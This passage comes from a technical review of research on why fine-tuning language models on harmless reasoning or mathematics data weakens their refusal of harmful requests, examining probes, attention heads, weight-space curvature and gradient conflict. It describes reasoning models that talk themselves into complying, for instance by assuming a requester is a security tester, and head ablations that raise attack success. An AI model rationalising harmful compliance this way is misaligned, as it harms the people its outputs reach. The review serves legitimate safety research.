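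Across prompts whose harmfulness score changed, the correlation between d and that change was 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that larger shifts away from refusal do more harm. But a shift away from refusal makes d negative, so a positive correlation supports their reading only if they subtracted the tuned model's score from the original's, and they don't state the order of subtraction.

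### Recognising harm but not refusing

Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe at every layer, separately for the original and tuned models. One distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, with about 98% accuracy before and after tuning in both models. The other predicted, for harmful prompts only, whether the model would refuse or comply. After tuning, its accuracy fell to the majority-class baseline, the score from always guessing the more common outcome.

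Harmful answers rose only to 20.3% and 25.3%, so the tuned models still refused about 80% and 75% of the requests. This contradicts the researchers' statement in the introduction that the refusal rate fell from over 90% to the level of random chance. The probe's accuracy did fall to a baseline, but that baseline is high because refusals remained common.

The probe's fall is also less dramatic than it sounds. The original 3B model complied with only about 26 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was already over 91% accurate. The probe first beat the baseline at layer 18, by 92.3% to 91.7%, a lead of about two prompts. AUC would have been a better measure for such unequal groups.

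The tuned models may also decide whether to refuse at a later point than the originals do. After training, 46% of the 3B model's replies and 60% of the 7B model's contained a thinking passage, which the original models never wrote. In the 3B model, 41.7% of the replies with such a passage were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the others. In the 7B model, the shares were 39.2% and 4.2%. The probes were applied at the end of the prompt, before any thinking, so they would miss a decision made during the thinking passage. A probe at the end of that passage would test this explanation.

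Other evidence supports the view that the models still recognise harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open reasoning models on StrongREJECT and found attack success rates of 60% to 95%, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from. When asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly called them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. Many justified complying in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that someone who asked how to steal credit-card data was a security tester.

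One of these models, s1.1-7B, was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of the two models that Zhu and colleagues trained. Yong and Bach derived a compliance direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by giving it opposing system prompts. On harmful requests, activations at the end of the prompt pointed strongly away from compliance in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and strongly towards it in s1.1-7B, so training had made the model more inclined to comply before it began to reason. When the researchers raised the model's perception of harm just after its reasoning had turned towards complying, refusals returned. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar contrast after harmless fine-tuning, where a compliance score rose greatly but perceived harm hardly changed.

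These models have kept the signal for harm. It is less clear whether they have also kept the signal for refusal, because the probe that predicted refusal stopped working. Running the transfer test described earlier with the original model's probe would help settle this.

### Penalising movement along the safety direction

Zhu and colleagues used the safety direction to change the training itself. Their Safety-Direction Penalty adds a term to the usual loss:

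L = L_CE + γ × (1/|M|) Σ d_ℓ².

L_CE is the ordinary loss on the reasoning data, M is a set of layers, d_ℓ is the movement along the safety direction in layer ℓ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute d_ℓ at each step, the method runs the same reasoning example with the LoRA matrices on and off and takes the difference. The training uses no harmful prompts. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) had already proposed a projection constraint, after finding that the refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning, especially in the first epoch. A fixed direction from the original model may therefore become less accurate as training goes on.

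With γ = 0.5 and the penalty on layers 15 to 19, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests, compared with 25.3% without the penalty and 13.3% before training. In the 3B model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 lowered the rate only to 18.7%, because later layers still moved as much as before. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered the rate to 10.0%, the same as before training. GPQA accuracy ended below its original level in both models, at 31.3% for the 7B model and 25.9% for the 3B model.

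Much of the 3B model's apparent recovery is a failure to finish an answer. Of its 300 replies, 270 counted as refusals, but 181 of these were repetitive loops and only 89 were ordinary refusals, with or without reasoning first. Some harmful content appeared in 56 of the loops. Counting those 56 replies as harmful would raise the harmful rate to 28.7%, although a fair comparison would need the same recount for the model trained without the penalty.

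In the 7B model, the penalty mainly reduced the share of replies with a thinking passage, from 60% to 18%. Replies that still had one were harmful 42% of the time, slightly more than the 39.2% before the penalty. If only the frequency of thinking had changed, the overall harmful rate would have been 0.18 × 39.2% + 0.82 × 4.2%, or about 10.5%, close to the measured 11.3%. The penalty seems to have made the model use its newly learned way of answering harmful requests less often, without making those answers safer.

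The rate of harmful answers did not rise or fall steadily with the strength of the penalty, γ. In the 3B model, it was 7.7% with γ = 0.01, 10.3% with 0.05, 18.0% with 0.1, 10.0% with 0.5, 9.3% with 1 and 13.3% with 5. Repeating the scoring changed the judge's scores by only about half a point, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause than scoring noise. Every run used the same random seed setting. The ten-point swing is as large as the loss the method is meant to prevent. Several runs per setting, including runs without the penalty, would show how much of the loss and recovery is real.

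### Models that kept refusing

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training in other settings and reported the failures. The table gives percentages before and after training. All runs used the same kind of reasoning data except the third, which used MetaMathQA, a set of math problems with step-by-step solutions but no marked thinking passages.

| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
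|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 → 20.3 | 29.7 → 28.6 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 0.4 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 → 25.3 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 10.4 → 10.8 | 10.4 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0 → 12.7 | 29.7 → 24.8 | 4.2 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 → 5.0 | 28.8 → 28.8 | 11.7 → 6.3 | 10.0 → 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0 → 30.7 | 41.5 → 19.0 | 26.3 → 2.9 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, first run | 7.0 → 6.3 | 38.4 → 46.7 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 20.0 → 13.3 |
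| Qwen2.5-14B, second run | 7.0 → 4.7 | 38.4 → 44.2 | 13.3 → 23.3 | 20.0 → 16.7 |

Only the first two runs met the criterion. The other five are not equally informative. Ministral lost most of its reasoning ability, so its training had evidently gone wrong, and its stable refusal rate is weak evidence about whether refusal competes with a skill. Gemma became worse at competition mathematics while its harmful answers fell by more than half, the opposite of what one would expect if refusal always broke first.

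The 14B model is the most serious counterexample. It made the largest gains on GPQA of any model in the study, 8.3 and 5.8 points, and refused slightly more often afterwards. The peak accuracy of the probe that predicted refusal also rose, from 95% to 97%. This model almost never wrote thinking passages, even on reasoning problems, which may be why it kept refusing. If so, the risk comes more from the habit of reasoning at length about a harmful request than from the skill itself.

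Size alone doesn't protect a model. Yong and Bach found the loss in reasoning models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The result for a given model also doesn't carry over from one training recipe to the next. The Dolly training that made Qwen2.5-14B more harmful in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while Zhu and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ in one 14B run and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the other, on different data.

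These results show that training a model on harmless reasoning data does not predictably weaken its refusal. Harmful answers rose by more than one point in three of Zhu and colleagues' seven runs and, after training on GSM8K, in four of Yan and colleagues' eight, for a total of 7 out of 15. The runs aren't a random sample of models or training recipes, so this fraction isn't an estimate of the risk.

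The whitened cosine could in principle predict this better, since both directions come from the original model and so are available before training. But Zhu and colleagues published it only for the two models in which refusal weakened. Calculating it for Gemma and the 14B model would be an easy test. If it is just as negative for them, it doesn't distinguish the models that will lose refusal from those that won't.

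## Checking whether attention has moved away from what triggers refusal

Refusal could also weaken if attention heads carried less evidence of harm to the position where the answer begins, even if the neurons and directions behind refusal stayed intact. There is only weak evidence that training on a harmless skill has this effect. Yan and colleagues compared attention in Qwen3-4B before and after training on GSM8K. The model gave more harmful answers after training, but the heads they had linked to refusal still attended to almost the same tokens.

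### How the signal reaches the answer

The start of the answer matters because refusals tend to open with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Producing such an opening depends on information from earlier in the prompt, and only attention heads move information between positions.

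A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. For two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, the first token's weight is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

Suppose the first token is a harmful word that carries a refusal signal of strength 1, and the second is a number that carries none. With attention scores of 2 and 0, the harmful word gets a weight of 0.88, so the head outputs a refusal signal of 0.88. If mathematics training raises the number's score to 3, the harmful word's weight and the head's refusal signal both fall to 0.27, even though the harmful word still has a score of 2 and carries a signal of strength 1.

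Many harmful requests contain no numbers, but they all contain the chat template. The signal may also travel in two steps, from the harmful words to the template tokens after them, and from there to the answer. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for this route in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They matched harmful and harmless instructions by length. For each head, they added up the attention that the last position of the prompt gave to the instruction and to the template tokens that follow it. The shift for region R is

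δ_R = α_R(harmful) − α_R(harmless),

where α_R is the average attention to that region. On harmful requests, some heads shifted strongly from the instruction to the template.

The researchers also copied activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones. Copying them in the template region raised the chance of compliance more than copying them in the instruction did. Anyone repeating this test should treat the last position separately, because it belongs to the template region and copying its full state would transfer the decision whether to refuse, as patching the final layer would.

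*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a similar concentration of the signal when the researchers inserted, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text much better than activations at the last generated token. Both studies examined finished models, so neither shows whether further training disturbs this route.

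### Refusal heads with thinking on and off

Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a written thinking passage. In Yan and colleagues' tests, it gave harmful answers to 22.94% of HEx-PHI requests with thinking on and 15.39% with thinking off. Turning thinking off adds a pair of thinking tags to the prompt with only blank space between them.

Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attended most to a different token in each of the two modes when the model generated its first token. In their example, a head in layer 10 attended most to the word "assistant" in the template (token 13) with thinking on, and to the blank space between the tags (token 17) with thinking off. The most influential of these heads were in the lower layers. They interpret the shift as a way of reducing rationalisation, which makes refusal easier.

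Some of the shift may have nothing to do with refusal, because the two modes differ in other ways. The blank space exists only when thinking is off, so no head could attend to it when thinking is on. The first generated token also normally starts the reasoning when thinking is on and the answer when it is off.

Removing the heads gives better evidence. With thinking off, removing them lowered a probe's refusal score at the blank space more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer did. The heads therefore seem to contribute to the refusal signal, but the probe score doesn't measure how many actual refusals depend on them.

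Yan and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the model trained on GSM8K. They took the quarter of heads that shifted most often and counted how many of 180 harmful requests showed the shift. The share fell by only 0.8%. But the average refusal score at the blank space fell by 44% in the layers after layer 22, from 0.336 to 0.188. The heads still attended to the same token, but the signal there had weakened. The training format may have contributed. The researchers placed reasoning steps between the same thinking tags, so the model may have learned to treat that region as a place for mathematics.

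This result is evidence against a large shift in attention, but a smaller shift could have gone undetected because the researchers recorded only which token had the largest weight. In the two-token example, raising the number's score to 1.8 cuts the refusal signal from 0.88 to 0.55, but the harmful word still has the larger weight, so the count would not change. The comparison also covers only one model.

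If attention no longer carried information about harm to the end of the prompt, activations there should separate harmful from harmless prompts less well. *DataShield* found that activations at the last token still clearly separated the two after harmless fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues' tuned model separated them less well than the original did, so the evidence is mixed. Even a clear drop would not show that attention caused it, because activations at the harmful words themselves could contain a weaker signal of harm.

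### What removing heads can show

Several studies have found attention heads that refusal seems to depend on. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that switching off selected heads significantly raised the attack success rate in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, with little effect on helpfulness. The two models share a pretrained base and their safety heads overlapped, so pretraining may partly determine which heads support refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how far their output at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. Masking a few of the top heads also undermined refusal.

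The finding doesn't hold for every model and way of selecting heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that switching off up to 20 safety heads in each of three models eliminated at most one refusal out of 39 to 50, although redirecting attention had a much larger effect. A head that is switched off adds nothing to the residual stream, and other heads may make up for it, whereas a redirected head can add misleading information. A shift in attention could therefore still weaken refusal even when switching heads off has little effect.

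Some heads may even reduce refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to follow the refusal signal through the thinking passages of reasoning models. In poorly aligned models, the signal rose to a plateau and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the passage. They passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Two of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had started at 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

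The fall in attack success is stronger evidence than the probe scores. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may detect harmful subject matter as well as an intention to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues warn that removing attention heads may harm the model's other abilities.

These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show that reasoning training created the heads that suppress refusal. Qwen3-Thinking also had reasoning training but showed little or no drop at the end of its thinking passages, so learning to reason doesn't inevitably cause the drop.

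Experiments that copy weights between models suggest that refusal depends more on MLP weights than on attention weights. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights of an aligned model into its unaligned partner. They tested the hybrids on sets of 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and its partner answered. In one set, copying the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B restored 19 refusals, and copying its attention weights restored 5. Across two pairs of models and three sets of prompts, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. However, the hybrid with RealSafe's MLP weights also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the one with its attention weights refused none.

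Part of the gap may come from the number of weights the researchers copied, because in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, the MLP blocks hold about four times as many weights as the attention blocks. The experiment also shows where safety training added refusal, but later skill training could damage refusal elsewhere in the model. Even if the attention weights stay the same, attention can change, because MLP blocks in earlier layers affect the scores that later heads calculate.

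### Training with and without the chat template

If refusal depends on template tokens, training that includes them should weaken refusal more than training on the same text without them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three small aligned models on Dolly with distillation, in which a student model learns to match both the reference answers and a larger teacher model's token probabilities. Some training runs used the chat template and others used plain text, but every test used the chat template. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

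| Student and benchmark | Before training | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training with the chat template raised the attack success rate in all six comparisons, by 3.5 to 32 points, and moved the refusal direction further from its original position. This is good evidence that the training format affects refusal, but Budathoki and colleagues didn't measure attention, and Dolly isn't limited to one skill.

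Plain-text training may have carried over less to chat prompts. The models trained on plain text scored 24 to 25 for overlap with reference answers, while those trained with the chat template scored 29 to 30. Training that changed the desired behaviour less could also have changed refusal less.

The damage to Gemma seems to depend on both the student's and the teacher's templates, although Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the student's. In their experiments, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 2.3 points when only the student used the chat template, 0.9 points when only the teacher did and 35.3 points when both did. With mismatched templates, the student may have changed less overall because the teacher's probabilities were harder to learn from.

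### Attention changes in studies of forgetting

Training can shift attention, at least when the data are harmful. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning seems to warrant, often including the first token of a prompt. They defined a head's sink divergence as its average attention to the sink on harmful requests followed by harmful answers, minus its average on harmful requests followed by refusals. As the harmful share of the training data rose from none to half, the number of heads with positive sink divergence increased from 553 to 580.

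That is a small change, and the comparison measures the effect of adding harmful data rather than the effect of harmless training. A count from before any fine-tuning would help separate the two. Liu, Lin and colleagues also switched off heads of each kind, but they say in one place that removing heads with positive divergence reduces harmful answers and in another that it increases them, so the test can't establish what those heads do.

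Other studies intervene on attention during training, which gives better evidence about causes, but they measure how much models forget tasks rather than changes in refusal. Dick, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, studied mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses MLP blocks based on the combined output of all the attention heads. Routing parts of that output separately reduced forgetting in Qwen3-0.6B from 11.2% to 4.5%. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning* (2026) reduced forgetting in small models by training different heads for different tasks. Changes to attention heads can evidently contribute to forgetting, but both methods could help even if the heads had never shifted their attention towards task tokens.

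*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that attention in early layers became more diffuse after training on a series of tasks. It also reports results from fine-tuning closed models such as Claude Mythos 5, which outsiders can't normally train, so its measurements are not reliable evidence.

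### Comparing attention in the original and tuned models

To check whether attention has moved, researchers give both models the same harmful prompts. For each head, they record how much attention the last position gives to the harmful words, the template, the first token and the rest of the prompt. They compare the results with those for harmless prompts of the same length to see whether any change is specific to harm, and with the usual control run on similar text to see whether learning the skill caused it. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers should therefore select heads using half the prompts and test them on the other half.

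Attention weights don't show how much refusal signal a head delivers. Let a be the weight on a token, and let c be the amount the head would add along the refusal direction if it gave that token all its attention. If training changes these to a′ and c′, the token's contribution changes by

a′c′ − ac = (a′ − a)c + a′(c′ − c).

The first term is the loss from moved attention, and the second is the loss from a weaker signal at the token. Suppose a falls from 0.88 to 0.50 and c from 1 to 0.8. The contribution falls by 0.48, of which 0.38 comes from the moved attention. In Yan and colleagues' tuned model, attention changed little and the probe score dropped a lot, which suggests that the second term mattered more.

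Researchers can next remove the suspected heads from both the original and the tuned model and score full answers. As in the stricter search for safety neurons, they should replace each head's output with its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. Random heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, serve as the control. If training moved the suspected heads' attention away from evidence of harm, removing them should make the original model refuse much less often and the tuned model only slightly less often. The same pattern would appear if the heads still attended to the right tokens but carried a weaker signal, so this check alone can't show that attention moved.

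Swapping attention patterns can show whether the tuned model refuses less because its attention has moved away from what triggers refusal or because the signal there has weakened. While the tuned model reads a harmful prompt, researchers replace its attention weights with the original model's and leave the information at each token unchanged. If refusals return, and the reverse swap makes the original model refuse less, moved attention is a likely cause. If refusals return only when researchers copy over the original model's information and keep the tuned model's attention weights, the signal has weakened. As a control, researchers can swap the patterns of random heads.

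In reasoning models, the refusal signal may drop only at the end of the thinking passage, so both models should also read the same thinking passage, up to its closing tag. If each model wrote its own, the passages would differ and the attention patterns wouldn't line up. Each swap needs a test on harmless requests, as cache patching does.

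## Working out why unrelated training reaches the weights behind refusal

Whether training weakens refusal through neurons, directions or attention, it first has to change weights that refusal depends on. It isn't obvious why training on arithmetic should do that. If refusal depends on a small part of a space with billions of dimensions, an update for an unrelated task should almost always miss that part. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the update does miss it at first, but that the curvature of the training loss then bends the update's path towards it. Other researchers think that the update overlaps with that part from the first step, or that refusal has no separate part of the weight space.

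### The odds of a random hit

A model's n weights can be treated as coordinates in an n-dimensional space. If only movement within a d-dimensional subspace affects refusal, then on average d/n of a random update's squared length lies in that subspace. This is because the squared coordinates of a random update of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and when the axes line up with the subspace, d of the coordinates lie inside it. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 dimensions that affect refusal, the fraction is one part in 8 million.

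Even a small overlap can cause a large loss, because a short move in a very sensitive direction can do as much damage as a long move elsewhere. The subspace may also be larger than in this example. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed refusal, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. If d/n were 0.03, a random update would have about 17% of its length in the subspace.

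The bigger problem is that training updates aren't random. At one token position, the gradient for a weight matrix is δvᵀ, where v is the activation entering the matrix and δ is the error signal from the loss. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between their inputs times the cosine between their error signals, so cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.05. Two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. A mathematics problem and a harmful request share the chat template and much ordinary language, so their gradients could easily overlap far more than random directions would.

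### The cost of moving the weights

Springer and colleagues treat refusal as one of several aligned skills, each with its own reference set of prompts x and ideal answers y. The model's utility for a skill, u(θ), is the average log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to those answers. They assume that the starting weights θ* reproduce the distribution of ideal answers exactly. No small change can then raise u, so its gradient is zero, and the loss from a change Δθ is approximately quadratic:

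u(θ*) − u(θ* + Δθ) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information for that skill. Moving the weights by 0.01 along a direction with a Fisher value of 1,000 raises the loss on the skill by 0.05. The same move along a direction with a value of 0.001 raises it by a millionth as much. The sensitive subspace M is spanned by the d directions with the largest Fisher values, which are the leading eigenvectors of F. The matrix P projects any change in the weights onto M.

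Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Low-rank sensitivity means that Fisher values are at least λ within M, while those outside it add up to no more than a small number ε. Initial orthogonality means that the first update almost misses M, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε. Curvature coupling means that the gradient gains a component in M as the weights move, with a strength of at least γ:

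‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ.

Here F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its Fisher value.

### How the path bends

The theory describes training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + (terms in t³ and higher).

The term −tg follows the original gradient, which is nearly orthogonal to M. The term ½t²Hg arises because the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can point into M.

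A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose k affects only the skill and s affects refusal. Let the task loss be −k + ks, and start from k = s = 0. The gradient with respect to s equals k, which is zero at the start, so the first update changes only k. Once k has grown, lowering s also reduces the task loss, so training lowers s even though the data contain nothing about refusal. After a short training time t, k is about t and s is about −½t², so s is about −0.005 at t = 0.1 and −0.02 at t = 0.2.

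### The quartic law

The drift into M grows as t², and the refusal loss grows as the square of the drift. If s has a Fisher value of 1,000, the loss in the example is 0.0125 at t = 0.1 and 0.2 at t = 0.2, so doubling a short run multiplies the loss by 16. In general, the drift weighted by F^½ is at least about ½γt², which makes the loss at least about

½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Springer and colleagues also write this as λγ²t⁴, but their formal definition of γ already includes the Fisher values. They suggest that refusal seems to fail suddenly because a quartic curve stays almost flat before climbing steeply. If the first update already points partly into M, the drift grows as t rather than t², and doubling a short run multiplies the loss by only four.

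The law is a lower bound for early training, and the published proof doesn't fully establish it. The quadratic formula's error can be proportional to ‖Δθ‖³, and the weights as a whole move a distance roughly proportional to t. The proof therefore subtracts a term in t³ from a term in t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times as large as t⁴, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The two-weight example doesn't have this problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. Extra assumptions about the directions outside M might repair the proof.

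Even with a repaired proof, quartic growth might appear only briefly. Any initial overlap with M contributes a drift proportional to t, which is larger than the t² term at the start, and higher powers of t dominate later. M can also rotate as the weights change, in which case the bound holds only if the coupling outweighs the rotation. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so their first step can point into M even when the gradient doesn't.

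The assumption that the starting model is perfect is also hard to reconcile with sharp curvature. Curvature tends to be low when a model almost always refuses harmful requests and to rise as refusals become less likely. This is consistent with the drop in sharpness that Guo and colleagues found after extra refusal training. A calculation based on the starting curvature would then underestimate the eventual loss. Springer and colleagues' weaker version of the assumption still requires the refusal skill to have zero gradient at the start.

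They did not measure the coupling γ in a language model. They call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive, though they also suggest that practitioners estimate γ before training. It may be cheaper than they imply, because the theory needs only the product Hg, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hg ≈ (g(θ* + hg) − g(θ*)) / h,

for a small number h. Researchers could also test the exponent by saving checkpoints during the first few updates and plotting refusal loss against t on logarithmic axes. A slope near 4 would support the curvature explanation, and a slope near 2 would point to overlap from the start.

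Springer and colleagues conclude that defences which project updates away from M protect refusal only temporarily. In the two-weight example, however, curvature cannot change s if a defence holds s at zero at every step. Such a defence could still fail if M rotates or if researchers locate M badly. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) tested a projector designed to stop training from shifting a model's activations on harmful prompts. The harmfulness score was 3.6% with the projector and 52.0% without it, while task accuracy was 28.0% and 28.6% respectively, so a projection can evidently keep working through a whole training run.

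### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler quantity than γ, called the Overlap Score. For each weight matrix, they calculated gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection R and used the results to estimate F. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, and vec(ΔW) lists the entries of ΔW as one long vector, the score is

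(R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW)).

Apart from the compression and a factor of 2, this is the quadratic estimate of the refusal loss.

They also report that F has only a few large eigenvalues, as low-rank sensitivity requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero. Guo and colleagues also compared refusal with science questions, again using 100 examples of each. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusal and 27% for science. Sensitivity is therefore concentrated for both, but more so for refusal.

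For the main test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table gives the average scores.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
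| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

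When training updated all the weights, the Overlap Score was substantially higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful data than for the benign datasets, a distinction anyone could have drawn by reading the data. The harder case is the set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers selected because they damage refusal despite looking harmless. Training Llama on these examples raised its harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but the Overlap Score didn't clearly separate the selected set from the benign data.

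Springer and colleagues describe overlap as low for the benign datasets, yet training on 100 GSM8K mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness almost as much as training on bad medical advice did. The same problems had little effect on Llama. Part of the difference could come from the learning rate, which was twice as high for Qwen. The study reports no ability scores that would show whether training damaged the models more generally.

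The score showed no clear relation to harmfulness after LoRA training. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score didn't rise after LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K.

The random projection may hide overlaps that matter. Compressing vectors to 4,096 numbers adds an error of about 1/64 to the cosine between them. Random directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have a typical cosine of 1/4,096, so an overlap 64 times as large as chance could be indistinguishable from this error. Springer and colleagues give the error as one possible reason for the failure on the selected Alpaca examples.

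The score also combines the direction of a weight change with its size, because doubling ΔW quadruples the score. A fair baseline would be the score of a random change with the same norm. If dividing by that baseline removed the differences between datasets, the raw score would mainly measure how far training moved the weights.

The score requires ΔW, which exists only after training, although Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance. Once the model is trained, researchers can test refusal directly. The score could be useful earlier if its value after a few updates predicted the final loss, but the study didn't test this.

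### Conflict from the first step

A simpler explanation is that the first update already weakens refusal. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that gradients from safety data lie in a low-rank subspace, while gradients from task data spread over many more dimensions. The two subspaces were often negatively correlated, so a step that improved performance on the task could weaken refusal. When they removed the conflicting part of the task gradients, the tuned models kept nearly all their original safety and still learned the task.

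These results are inconsistent with initial orthogonality. They also cast doubt on the assumption of a perfect starting model, since such a model would have no average safety gradient for the task to oppose. But gradient conflict can't explain everything, because even low-conflict data broke refusal in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Curvature or general damage could account for that result.

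*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) also reports opposing gradients, but for flawed training data. It compared insecure code written for ordinary requests with identical code written for users who wanted it for teaching or research. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients from the two sets were often unrelated or negatively correlated. Giordani centred the gradients before comparing them, which could have created the opposition if it meant subtracting the average over both sets. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

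### Similar safety and task data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusal is more fragile when its training data resemble the later task. They trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and mixed in safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the next task, as measured by a model's activations. With 5,000 safety examples, harmfulness after Alpaca training was 44.7% for similar data and 39.7% for dissimilar data. After SAMSum training, it was 39.0% for similar data and 35.7% for dissimilar data.

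The largest gap, 10.3 points, came from Alpaca runs that also included safety examples in the later training. Some results don't fit the pattern. With only 1,000 safety examples, the model was more harmful after Alpaca when those examples were random (56.3%) than when they were similar (48.3%). The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Using 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 lowered harmfulness after SAMSum by 12 to 16 points, while choosing dissimilar examples over similar ones lowered it by 3 to 7.

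Similarity between texts may be a rough proxy for conflict between their gradients. Similar texts tend to produce similar inputs v to each weight matrix, which increases the overlap between their gradients. But whether those gradients reinforce or oppose each other depends on the error signals δ, which can't be inferred from the similarity of the texts.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

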